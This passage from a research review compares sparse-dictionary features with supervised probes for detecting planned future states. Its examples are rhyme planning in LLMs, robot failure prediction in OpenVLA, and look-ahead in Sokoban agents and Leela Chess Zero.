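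Next, they suppressed the sound features at the end of the first line and amplified those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The features influenced the ending, but they represented a sound the model had just read, not a particular word it would write later.

The second line didn't seem to lead towards the new rhyme, either. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from lines written with and without steering, then had the steered model complete both sets, and it produced the new rhyme about equally often for each. The test could have missed a modest effect, though, because steering pushed the model towards the new rhyme in both cases.

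Maar and colleagues found more evidence of preparation at the line break. Feature 5862 in a layer 20 sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B responded to words that rhyme with "night". In a sample of 100 couplets with this rhyme, the feature also tended to be active at the line break after the first line, but not at the one after the second.

This comparison is a useful control because the same rhyming sound comes just before both line breaks. If the feature were only left over from the previous word, it should be active at both. Instead, it was active only where the model still had a rhyme to write. The feature doesn't distinguish "light" from "bright", so it may still be a memory of the sound that the model keeps until it has written the rhyme.

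In Llama 3.1 8B, Maar and colleagues found a similar feature, number 63080 in layer 25. It also responded to words that rhyme with "night", but at the following line break its activity was no higher than on words from another rhyme family. Steering at the line break with directions derived from labelled rhymes also had no strong effect. Both the dictionary and the steering results indicate that the model doesn't usefully represent the rhyme at the line break.

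Feature 5862 also influences what Gemma 2 9B writes. After a first line ending in "weep", Maar and colleagues subtracted the direction of a feature for the "-eep" sound at the line break and added the direction of feature 5862. The second line then rhymed with "night" in 832 of 1,000 samples. The effect is strong, but it comes from only one prompt, and the researchers had chosen both features for their association with the two sounds.

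Steering between the individual words "light" and "night", again using labelled couplets, changed the probability of a given ending by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. The line break in these models seems to contain much more information about the rhyming sound than about the exact word.

Nainani and colleagues tested the carrot couplet on Gemma 2 2B, which has about 2.6 billion parameters. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and none of its features met their criteria for planning. The features behind "habit" included some for sounds and some for compulsion, such as "had to grab". The features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the last step. The researchers conclude that the model improvised, although this is a single poem.

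### The census and the patching test

Jacopin tested the claim about the line break more broadly, in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. He combined the models with open transcoders and different rhymes to make seven main test cases.

In his first tests, the prompt was a four-line poem that stopped just before the final rhyming word. He suppressed features for the poem's own rhyme, injected a feature for a different one, and repeated this at every position. A larger set of tests covered 444 pairs of a prompt and an injected feature. The injection had a detectable effect in 247 of them, and the effect was always strongest at the last position and almost absent at the line breaks.

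The location of the peak is weak evidence about planning, because random features also had their greatest influence on the next word when Jacopin injected them at the last position. From there, their directions could act on the output directly. The lack of an effect at the line break is more informative, because the intervention had worked there in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

To find out whether he had injected the wrong features, Jacopin examined every feature active at the line breaks, at two positions in the middle of lines, and at the end of the prompt. He counted a feature as anticipating the rhyme if the 20 words it promoted most included at least two from the rhyme group, or if its direction was close enough to that of the target word. The table shows the percentage of active features that qualified.

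| Model and transcoder | Rhyme | Line breaks | Middle of lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 426,000 features | -out | 0.00% | 0.28% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 524,000 features | -ee | 1.02% | 2.06% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 16,000 per layer | -ation | 0.38% | 0.41% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20,000 per layer | -teen | 0.026% | 0.030% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 20,000 per layer | -teen | 0.050% | 0.042% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20,000 per layer | -ation | 0.545% | 0.518% |
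| Qwen3-1.7B, 20,000 per layer | -ation | 0.758% | 0.692% |

Jacopin writes that the share at the line breaks never exceeds the share in the middle of lines, but it is slightly higher in the last three rows. Because the census used only one prompt per row, these differences are too small to suggest a plan, but the overall result is also weaker evidence than a census of many poems would be. The census judges features by their output directions, so it can miss the same kinds of features as his original search.

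The census exposed an error in his earlier work. His code had read the activity from the wrong point in each layer, which made three rhyme features appear active at the end of a prompt. When he read from the point the transcoder was trained on, all three had zero activation.

The prompts in these tests left the models only one word to write, so there was little to plan. Jacopin therefore ended the prompt at the line break before the last line and had the models write the whole line. He sampled 8,640 lines, some without intervention and some with features at the line break suppressed, injected, or both.

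The intervention had a strong but very brief effect. With one Gemma transcoder, the injected word, "around", became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples. A typical result was "Around the town, she went about", which still has the original "-out" rhyme. The line ended in the injected rhyme group in 38 of the 720 samples, compared with 21 without steering. Excluding lines that ended with "around", the counts were 23 and 17, a difference that could easily be chance. The other three model–transcoder combinations produced at most four such endings.

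Jacopin also argues that steering removed rhymes that the model would otherwise have produced, because excluding every line that contains "around" reduces the number of endings in the injected group from 17 to zero. But 703 of the 720 steered lines contain the word, so only 17 lines remain. At the normal rate, one would expect fewer than one such ending among them, so finding none is weak evidence. His main result doesn't depend on this argument. Even in the least sensitive combination, the experiment could have detected a change in about 6% of lines, far below the 70% reported for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

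For his last test, which didn't use a dictionary, he wrote pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line. That word set a different rhyme in each poem. He then replaced one poem's activity at the following line break with the other's, in every layer, and had Gemma 2 2B write the next line. The new line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the replacement, a difference that isn't statistically significant (p = 0.12). The model kept to the original rhyme in 30% of lines with the replacement and 28% without it.

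Activity at the line break differed between the two poems, so it contained some information about the preceding word, but the model didn't use that information for the rhyme. The replacement left the activity at the preceding word unchanged, so the model could still get the original rhyme from there. The test rules out the line break as the main source of the rhyme in this model, but not a plan stored at the preceding word.

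### Preparing for a word that comes sooner

The evidence is clearer when the later word is only one or two words away. Hanna and Ameisen gave their Qwen models 458 descriptions of professions and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending here is "an accountant", so the model must anticipate the noun to choose the right article. The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest models always wrote "a".

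Traced features for words such as "accountant" were already active when the models predicted the article. Hanna and Ameisen set these features to zero in examples the models had got right, which made "an" less likely. Multiplying the features by five in examples the models had got wrong made "an" more likely, whereas amplifying random features did not help. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a", probably because the models tend to predict "a" anyway.

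The models seem to use a feature for a noun such as "accountant" to activate a separate feature for the article "an". When the researchers blocked the noun feature's influence on other features, most of its effect on "an" disappeared. If the noun feature mainly promoted "an" directly, because the two words often occur together, most of the effect would have remained.

A model can have the information it needs to produce a later word without using it to choose an earlier one. In another task, sentences described some animals leaving a group, and the model had to write "is" before "1" and "are" before larger numbers. Small models could compute the number but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

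Nainani and colleagues found similar cases in computer code. In one, they asked Gemma 2 2B to write a function that arranges digits into the largest possible number. The model first wrote "digits" and then called a sorting function. A feature promoting "sort" was active just before the model wrote "digits". When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model started with a different variable and never sorted the digits. The version trained to follow instructions handled such cases better than the base version, although both showed signs of planning.

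### Why the results on rhyme conflict

Claude 3.5 Haiku may plan rhymes because it is larger. Jacopin estimates it is 100 to 1,000 times the size of his models. The tests on articles support this explanation, since performance improved with size within one family of models. Steering towards a new rhyme also worked better in the larger Qwen models, and steering towards a specific word worked better in Gemma 3 27B than in Gemma 2 9B.

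Differences in training or design must matter as well as size. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B but not in Qwen3 32B, the largest model they tested. None of these studies combined tracing, a census and patching on one large open model, which would be the most direct test of the explanation.

The smaller models could instead have plans that their dictionaries don't reveal. Lindsey and colleagues found no features for the planned word in half of their poems, which is consistent with this. Jacopin's results also varied greatly with the dictionary and the choice of feature. In the same Qwen model, for the same rhyme, the highest probability of the injected word was 0.009 with one transcoder and 0.0000015 with another. Within the first transcoder, choosing a different feature changed the largest effect from 3.5 times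 the baseline to 33,860 times. Failing to find a plan with one dictionary and one hand-picked feature is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

His patching test makes this explanation less likely for the line break in Gemma 2 2B, because the test transferred all the activity there, including anything a dictionary could not represent. The agreement between the two methods in Llama 3.1 8B is also evidence against it. A plan could still be somewhere else, since steering at the last word of the first line changed the later rhyme in all 23 models that Maar and colleagues tested.

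Alternatively, the small models may have no plan for a particular word and choose the rhyme when they reach it. This fits Nainani and colleagues' poem, the late lookup that Hanna and Ameisen traced, and Jacopin's failure to change the rhyme by intervening at the line break. But Jacopin no longer presents this explanation as a finding, because the evidence for it is an absence of effects.

A strict version, in which the coming rhyme has no influence until the last word, is hard to reconcile with some of the other results. Maar and colleagues' regeneration test suggested that in every model, the earlier words of the second line lead towards the rhyme at least somewhat. In Gemma 2 9B, they found two attention heads (parts of a layer that move information between words) that carried 59–93% of the steering effect in four examples. These heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the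 second line, but usually affected the output only towards the end of the second line.

The small models therefore probably keep the rhyming sound at the word where they read it and use it late in the next line, with some influence on the words just before the rhyme. Some larger models also represent the sound at the line break. Almost all the evidence that a model chooses a specific word at the line break comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

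### Features for a robot's next action

Robot policies allow another kind of test, because a simulator records what the robot did after each step. Many recent policies, such as OpenVLA, are vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and a written instruction and produce the robot's movements.

Ahmed and colleagues looked for features of both the present state and the next action. They listed the possible names before examining any activity. Some names described states, such as "bowl grasped", and others described decisions, such as "gripper closing next" or "arm going down next". A feature received a name only if its precision and recall passed set minimums, and kept it only if they passed again on new episodes. The team therefore used recorded facts about the robot and its surroundings to name the features, but not to train the dictionary.

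Single units and random directions in the same policy produced no names that stayed accurate on new episodes, so the dictionary found something that a search over arbitrary directions did not. Ahmed and colleagues also fixed individual features at high values while OpenVLA controlled a robot. For 12 of 14 kinds of movement, this raised the share of steps in the named direction from 0–25% to at least 92%. Random features fixed at the same strength had no such effect.

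These experiments show that the features can control movement, but the features are matched to the coming action, like a chess feature for the next move. The gripper's current position could also easily explain the match, since a gripper that has just reached a bowl will usually close next. The most useful moments are those when the feature for closing is active but the one for "gripper near bowl" is not. The policy may then be about to close the gripper too early. Ahmed and colleagues use this combination to explain failures, and it would also be a good test of whether the "closing next" feature predicts the action better than the gripper's position does.

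Their failure alarm is trained separately, with supervision, on episodes labelled as successes or failures. It uses how often each named feature has been active recently. For one policy, it scored a failure higher than a success 99.1% of the time, compared with 98.8% when using the original activity. But the failed examples used for training began only after the robot dropped the object for the last time or fell behind the usual progress of a successful run, so the alarm learned to recognise failures already under way, not to predict them far in advance.

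### Features that warn of failure

*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026) asked whether OpenVLA's features could predict failure while the robot could still recover. The researchers recorded 500 attempts at ten simulated household tasks, of which 51.6% succeeded. They trained a dictionary of 2,048 features on the model's activity, then trained a supervised predictor on those features with the final outcomes as labels.

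To find out when it was too late to recover, they restored saved states from each failed attempt and let the policy continue several times from each state. They defined the point of no return as the moment after which the estimated chance of success stayed at or below 10%. An alarm counted as useful only if it came before that point.

| Failure probability that triggers the alarm | Successful attempts with a false alarm | Failures flagged before the point of no return | Median warning |
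|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

A warning of 70 to 190 steps is much longer than the lag to a robot's next action, but a long warning can still be uninformative. An alarm that sounded at the start of every attempt would give the longest possible warning without distinguishing failures from successes. At the lowest threshold, the tested alarm sounded in nearly two-thirds of the successful attempts.

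A better measure is how often the predictor gave a failure a higher score than a success. Before the point of no return, it did so 71% of the time with sparse features and 65% with the original activity (chance is 50%). The margins of error overlap widely, so the dictionary may not have improved the prediction.

Rogers and colleagues compared the predictor's accuracy with a baseline that received no input and always gave the more common outcome at each time step. The baseline accounts for successful attempts ending sooner, which leaves mostly failures at later steps, but not for the current scene or the task. OpenVLA succeeded in 80% of attempts to put a book in a desk organiser but only 12% of attempts to put two coffee pots on a stove, so a predictor could beat the baseline just by recognising the task.

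This concern is more serious because Rogers and colleagues used activity from the policy's first layer, averaged over the parts of the image. Activity at that stage is probably close to a description of what the camera sees, so it is unlikely to contain a plan.

They also used outcomes to choose individual features. For each feature, they took the 30 attempts in which its 40-step average peaked highest and counted how many succeeded. For feature 480, 29 of the 30 failed. A feature that only recognised the coffee-pot task would have about 26 failures in its top 30, but feature 480's top 30 came from four different tasks, so task recognition can't be the whole explanation. Failed attempts also last longer, which gives any feature more time to reach a high peak.

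The features appear to describe the present. When feature 480 was highly active, the robot was usually almost motionless near the object it was meant to move. Feature 1578 was active while the robot carried an object towards a basket, and 28 of its top 30 attempts succeeded. Features like these can help predict the outcome because a stuck robot will often fail and one already carrying the right object will often succeed.

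Rogers and colleagues checked such descriptions on new video clips, using Paulo and colleagues' test of how well a description predicts where a feature is active. The average score over 12 combinations of feature and task was 0.76, compared with 0.58 for descriptions assigned to the wrong features. This supports the descriptions of what the robot was doing, but doesn't test whether the features contain further information about the outcome. Testing that would require a baseline that receives the task, the elapsed time, and the positions and speeds of the robot and the objects.

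## Comparing unsupervised methods with supervised probes

When an unsupervised search finds little information about future states, the network's activity may contain little, or the search may have missed it. Training a supervised probe on the same network can help distinguish these explanations. The closest comparison is in Sokoban, where researchers have tried probes, sparse autoencoders and visual inspection on the same trained agent.

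### Probes for a Sokoban agent's moves

The agents in these studies have a memory laid out like the board. Each of their three layers stores 32 numbers for every square, so a probe can read the activity at one square and predict what will happen there. A *channel* is one of these 32 numbers, taken across the whole board.

For each square, the probes in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* predict the direction of the agent's next step onto it and the direction of the next box push off it, or "never" for either. The researchers can assign these labels only after an episode ends, but a recorded game then provides them for every square at every step. The probes are small, with 32 weights for each of the five possible answers.

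Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a similar agent for about eight times as long and tested their probes on levels that greedy play can't solve. They also used the probes for steering. If w is a probe's direction for the chosen answer and h is the activity, the steered activity is

h′ = h + max(0, α − w·h) · w / ‖w‖²

This raises the probe's score for that answer to α, unless it is already higher. An attempt succeeded if the agent then did what the new answer implied.

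| Target of the probe | F1 | Steering success | Success with at least one of three alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next box push from a square | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the agent next leaves a square | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The researchers added the last column because the agent tended to resist pushes that would have left a box stuck. However, repetition alone would produce almost the same figures, since three independent attempts at the average rates would succeed at least once in 87%, 20%, 16% and 13% of cases. The average rates are therefore the better guide, and by that measure only the box probe has a strong effect.

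The box probe also identified at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened. This figure counts only pushes that took place, so it doesn't reflect false alarms. Even so, 50 steps is much further ahead than anyone has convincingly predicted from sparse features in chess or robot policies.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, directions from the final layer's probes steered the agent much more reliably than random directions. With the probe directions, the agent walked the intended longer route in 98.8% of levels and pushed a box along the intended longer route in 80.6%. With random directions, it did so in 27.8% and 4.1%.

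The two studies used very different tests. In the more successful one, the researchers hand-built levels with a clear choice between two routes and suppressed the shorter route at every step. Taufeeque and colleagues instead tried to change individual moves throughout difficult levels, where the agent is often pushing a box and its plan for the box may decide where it walks. The results are compatible, but the 98.8% and 7.1% figures measure different things.

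### The channels behind the probes

Taufeeque and colleagues also trained Top-K sparse autoencoders on their agent, with 16 to 64 times as many features as the 32 numbers at each square. They kept dictionaries that explained more than 90% of the variance and looked through the features by eye. The ones they could interpret marked targets, solved and unsolved boxes, and the agent's next move. For three of the four moves, the F1 scores were:

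| Next move | Best single channel | SAE feature | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 88.7% | 87.6% | 91.9% |
| Left | 85.1% | 76.2% | 85.0% |
| Right | 91.7% | 85.8% | 92.2% |

Averaged over all four moves, the SAE features scored 5.9 points below the channels. The feature for "left" had a precision of 96.1% but a recall of only 63.2%, which is consistent with the dictionary splitting the move across several features. The dictionary added little in this network because every feature the researchers could interpret already existed as a single channel.

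The reported SAE features concern the present board or the next move, yet the box probe, which read the same layers, could predict pushes far into the future. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found much of the missing information by inspecting all 96 channels of the same agent. They labelled 20 channels as showing where boxes would go, 10 as showing where the agent would walk, and 29 as combining several directions. They call these 59 the *path channels*. Of the rest, eight represented the next move, eight mostly marked targets, and 21 had no clear meaning.

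So the information was present in single units, and the sparse dictionaries may have contained it too. The published examples of SAE features came from the last layer, which has only four of the 20 box channels. Many channels are also shifted by a square or two relative to the board, which makes a match harder to see. The failure could therefore have come from the search through the features rather than from fitting the dictionaries.

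One of several checks on the labels was to erase what chosen channels had stored from the previous step, so that the network had to recompute these channels from the current observation. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

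When each channel's activity was predicted from five facts about the current board, such as the positions of boxes and targets, the correlation stayed below 20% for every channel. Adding future movements raised the average to 66.4% for the box channels. The current-board facts are a useful baseline, but probably a weak one, since even channels that mark targets stayed below 20%. With future movements included, the channels without a clear meaning also reached 40.2%, so a moderate correlation with future moves isn't enough to identify a path channel.

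Steering gave the most direct comparison with the probes. Changing the box channels made the agent take an alternative action in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the box probe, but the margins of error overlap, so this isn't a clear advantage. For the agent's own movement, the channels succeeded in 53.2% of cases and the probe in 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. This explanation fits the large difference for the agent's movement better than the small one for boxes.

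This discovery was only partly unsupervised. The researchers didn't have to fit a model to the activity, but they used future moves to label and check the channels, and the earlier probes had already shown that the agent stored its plan square by square. Their automatic version relies even more on labels, because it selects a channel only if its activity separates squares where a future move will happen from squares where it won't, with an AUC above 0.95. (The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen square of the first kind has higher activity than a randomly chosen square of the second.) This method recovered the hand-labelled box and agent channels with an F1 of 73.7%, and it found 28 to 36 planning channels in each of four other agents trained from different starting weights.

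Inspecting the channels revealed information about later pushes that the probes could not. Suppose one box will cross a square going right and another will later cross it going down. Until the first box has passed, the probe's label for that square is "right", so "down" never appears in the training labels for those steps. Taufeeque and colleagues found that separate long-term channels already held the later push during this time. When the earlier push was over, the information moved into a short-term channel.

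A probe can show that a plan changed, but its weights don't show how the network changed it. Because each channel had a fairly clear meaning, the researchers could also read the weights between channels. Some weights extend a path by one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Walls produce negative activity, which spreads back along the path and erases it. When a box had two equally good routes, both appeared at first, and then the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. After the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

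### Predicting a later move in chess

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* whether Leela Chess Zero represents the move it will make after its opponent's reply. They call this the third move, counting the network's own move as the first and the reply as the second.

They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela could solve but a weaker version could not. Each had a single best line of play. For the final comparison they trained a *bilinear* probe, which scores pairs of squares. If h(y) is the activity at square y, and t₁ is the square where the first move ends, the probability that the third move ends on y is

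Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax over y of [h(y)ᵀ Uᵀ V h(t₁) + c]

Training sets the matrices U and V and the constant c, and the softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. After layer 12 of Leela's 15 layers, the probe predicted the right square 92% of the time. On a copy of Leela with random weights, the same kind of probe was right 15% of the time.

The random copy shows that the probe's accuracy depends partly on what Leela learned in training. It doesn't show that Leela represents a later position, because training could also have produced features for threats on the present board, and a probe could predict the third move from those. The weaker version of Leela would be a stricter baseline. If a probe could predict the third move almost as well from its activity, features for present threats would explain much of the result.

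The researchers also kept only 2.5% of the puzzles they started with. In 83% of those, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, typically to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% before filtering. The main results were weaker when the two squares differed. The 92% figure therefore applies to difficult puzzles that Leela has solved, many of them involving sacrifices, and not to chess in general.

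Causal tests strengthen the case. Jenner and colleagues slightly altered each position, then copied the activity at one square from the altered position into the original run. In the tenth layer, copying the square where the third move ends reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. In each puzzle, 61 squares had no special role, and copying the most influential of them reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

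One attention head often carried information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. That link was the strongest of the head's 4,096 links between squares in 29.8% of puzzles. Removing it alone reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, while removing all the head's other links had much less effect.

One illustration in the supervised work happens to have the same key moves as the knight sacrifice on g6 that Lin and colleagues analysed with sparse features in a newer version of Leela. The supervised work found the same kind of connection between the squares of the later and earlier moves, and measured how often it mattered over thousands of puzzles. The sparse features described the information more specifically, but only in a handful of positions.

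### Longer lines and the question of search

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves. It grouped puzzles by which moves end on the same square. In a "112" puzzle, for example, the first two moves end on one square and the third on another, while in a "123" puzzle all three end on different squares.

These groups of puzzles differed greatly. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had identified was very important in 112 puzzles and much less important in the others. Patching the square of the fifth move had a strong effect in some groups and almost none in others. Probes could still find the seventh move slightly better than in a random network, but their accuracy fell steadily the further ahead the move was. An average over all puzzles hides most of this variation, so a probe's score is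 weak evidence about any given type of position.

Cruz also found that probes could partly predict the opponent's replies, but patching the squares of those replies had no significant direct effect when they differed from the squares of the player's moves. The network may use the information indirectly, or the probes may have found information that the choice of move doesn't depend on.

Whether this counts as search depends on the definition. Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several possible plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best. Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play in each puzzle, and they explicitly leave open whether Leela compares alternatives. Cruz studied alternatives in 609 puzzles and found that damaging the squares of one line often made Leela choose the other. This is consistent with search, but a network that scored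 each first move by a separate rule would also switch to its second choice if somebody damaged the first.

The Sokoban networks also seem to look ahead, but saying that they search still requires better evidence. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* likens the agent's behaviour to a search that runs from boxes and targets at the same time. Taufeeque and colleagues found no representation of the value of each plan, and concluded with low confidence that their agent doesn't search by their definition. Their later analysis of the channels suggests that the strength of a path's activity partly serves as its value. In one level, they planted a short and a long route in the agent's memory, each two squares short of completion. The agent chose the long one because its activity was stronger when it reached the target.

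### Checks on the present board and on text

Comparing the methods on how well they recover the current board avoids the question of what the network is planning, because the positions of the pieces are known. In the chess and Othello models that Karvonen and colleagues studied, linear probes recovered the board more completely than the best sparse autoencoders. A 2024 forum report states a much worse result for sparse autoencoders in its title, *Sparse Autoencoders find only 9/180 board state features in OthelloGPT*.

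A count like this depends heavily on the matching rule. If a dictionary splits "black piece on d3" across twenty features, no single feature will match it well, although the twenty together might. Karvonen and colleagues allowed features to combine, which is more generous and probably a fairer measure of what the dictionary retains. Counting single features better measures how easy the dictionary is to read.

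*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025), which also studies an Othello model, is more favourable to sparse autoencoders. It argues that they separate the elements of a position more cleanly, whereas probes mainly pick up whatever helps with the classification they were trained on. This doesn't contradict the other results, because a sparse autoencoder can separate elements more cleanly than probes do and still miss more of the board.

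In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested whether a dictionary helps on text when labels are available. They compared probes trained on selected SAE features with ordinary probes trained on the raw activity, including in conditions where a dictionary might be expected to help, such as few examples, unbalanced classes and wrong labels. The SAE probes did better on some datasets but had no consistent advantage overall.

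The robot policies fit this pattern, since sparse features predicted failure only slightly better than the original activity did. An SAE can't add information to the activity, so at best its features make a supervised task easier. With enough labels, a linear probe can find the useful direction without the SAE.

The two approaches have given more consistent results on rhymes. Maar and colleagues' labelled directions and sparse features both indicated a rhyme at the line break in Gemma 2 9B, and neither did in Llama 3.1 8B. Likewise, an HMM fitted to bursts of rat activity located the running animal almost as accurately as a supervised decoder. Unsupervised methods seem to do well when the variable is prominent, as position is in the hippocampus, and poorly when it is one detail among many.

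### Why labels help so much with a weak signal

Suppose a researcher records network activity at one step in the corridor during 1,000 T-maze runs. The activity has 51 axes, each with noise of standard deviation 1. On one axis, the plan adds 0.4 before a left turn and subtracts 0.4 before a right turn. Anyone who knew that axis could predict the turn correctly 66% of the time.

A very simple probe subtracts the average activity before right turns from the average before left turns and uses the result as its direction. With 1,000 labelled runs, it would be right about 64% of the time, close to the best possible score. PCA has to find the same axis from the slight extra variance that the plan creates. In large samples, its leading axis begins to line up with the plan only when

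(plan variance) / (noise variance) > √(number of axes / number of runs)

The ratio on the left is 0.16, so PCA needs about 2,000 runs to start detecting the plan. With 1,000, its leading axis would mostly reflect noise.

But unlabelled activity is often easy to collect. With 100,000 runs, the leading axis would predict the turn about 65% of the time, slightly better than the probe trained on 1,000 labelled runs. More data can make up for missing labels as long as the plan is the only structured signal. If the agent's position also varies, the leading axis will track position instead, however many runs the researcher adds.

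More data also can't solve the problem of *identifiability*, which arises when different explanations fit the activity equally well. Suppose two independent variables, z₁ and z₂, follow normal distributions with the same variance and produce the activity through x = Az. For any rotation R,

x = Az = (ARᵀ)(Rz)

The rotated variables Rz have exactly the same distribution as the original variables z. If z₁ is the strength of a plan and z₂ is running speed, a 45° rotation replaces them with two mixtures of plan strength and speed. We cannot tell from the activity which pair is correct, however much of it we record.

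Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved a more general version of this in 2019, in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Without assumptions about the model and the data, unsupervised learning can't single out the separate variables that produced the data. Each method therefore relies on some assumption. An SAE assumes few features are active at once, an HMM assumes discrete states, and slow feature analysis assumes the interesting signals change slowly. A method may easily find a plan that fits its assumption. Labels remove the ambiguity because speed and plan have different relationships to the turn.

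The assumption behind an unsupervised method may also fit several variables at once. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) examines a method for finding a language model's knowledge by comparing statements with their negations. If the model represents one as true, it should represent the other as false, so the method searches for a direction with this pattern. Farquhar and colleagues proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the same condition. In their experiments, the method often found a more prominent feature of the text instead of the model's knowledge.

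Something similar could easily happen in the T-maze. A researcher might run the agent in each maze and in its mirror image, then look for a component that takes opposite values in the two. The plan to turn left or right would fit this description, but so would the memory of the cue or the side of the corridor along which the agent walks. The search would probably find whichever of these has the strongest signal.

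### What a probe's score can hide

A probe trained on labels may learn to solve the task itself from information about something else. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed *control tasks* to detect this. For language, they gave each word a random label and trained the probe to predict it. There is no reason for the network to represent random labels, so a high score means that the probe can memorise them. The *selectivity* of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

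For the T-maze, the researcher could toss a coin for each of the 51 squares and train a probe to predict the result from the activity. The activity encodes the square, so a flexible probe could learn all 51 results. If it correctly predicted 95% of real turns and 90% of coin tosses, its selectivity would be only five percentage points. Even a linear probe with 26 adjustable weights can fit about half of all possible left-right labellings of the 51 squares, if the activity patterns are in no special arrangement.

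A game often repeats the same levels, so a future-state probe with enough weights may learn which level leads to which turn, and then score well on every new run of those levels. Testing on new levels prevents that. In addition, the control task measures how much the probe could have learned from an arbitrary link between activity and answer.

A probe can also predict its target by reading a different variable that correlates with it. Taufeeque and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the Sokoban agent's own estimate of its future reward. The probes explained between 97.7% and 99.7% of the variance, depending on the layer. But the agent receives a small penalty for each step, and the researchers suspect that the probe was indirectly counting the squares the agent was going to visit. If so, the high score would be evidence that the network represents a path, not that it calculates value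 separately.

### Gains and losses

| | Supervised probe | Unsupervised components with post-hoc matching |
|---|---|---|
| Labels needed | One for every training example | A few to name clear components, more to choose among many and test them |
| Sensitivity | Can find weak signals with a moderate number of labels | May miss a signal that is weak, rare or unsuited to the method's assumptions |
| Unexpected findings | Limited to targets that somebody chose | Possible, but only if somebody recognises the component |
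| False positives | The probe learns the task, memorises levels or uses a related variable | The researcher picks a lucky match or misreads a related variable |
| Unexecuted plans | Count as errors if the label is the final action, though the probe's output may still show them | Can have their own components, but naming these requires other evidence |
| Interpretability | Gives a direction for a known target, which may mix several parts of the network | Can expose separate parts and their connections, or leave most of them unexplained |

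The row on unexecuted plans needs care because the Sokoban probes decoded plans that the agent later revised, even though the training labels contained only what happened. The network seems to represent a discarded push much like one it carries out. A probe trained mostly on executed plans can therefore recognise a discarded one if the two look alike in the activity, but it would miss rejected plans if an agent stored them separately.

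### Using both

When outcomes are available, it is usually better to start with a probe. A probe gives a quick estimate of whether the activity contains information about future states, at which layer, and how many steps ahead. A low score from a well-designed probe is also more informative than a failed clustering. The Sokoban researchers started with probes, then looked for the channels carrying the information the probes had decoded.

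In a T-maze, the researcher could combine the methods in this order:

1. Train a probe for the turn on half of the mazes, with a present-state baseline and a control task.
2. Fit an unsupervised model to a much larger set of runs, without using the turns.
3. On new mazes, compare each component with the probe's output as well as with the turn.
4. Steer with the probe's direction and the matching components at the same strength, and compare the effects.

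Comparing an unsupervised component with a supervised probe's output is useful when plans change. If the agent decides to go left, then meets an obstacle and goes right, a component that represents the original plan will match the probe's early output but not the final turn. This match doesn't prove that the component represents the plan, because it and the probe could share a mistake, such as responding to the cue. Giving the reversal signal in a random half of the runs would separate those possibilities.

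Clustering before probing makes more sense when nobody knows which variable to look for. Rubin and colleagues would probably have missed "trajectory phase" if they had chosen a variable before clustering the activity. Once researchers have identified such a variable, they can easily label data for it and train a probe to measure it in new animals or networks far more precisely than the original clusters could.

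Unsupervised methods are also the natural choice for studying sleep and how a network builds a plan from its parts. But if the aim is only to predict a known event, such as a robot dropping a cup, from plenty of labelled recordings, the evidence so far gives little reason to fit a dictionary first.
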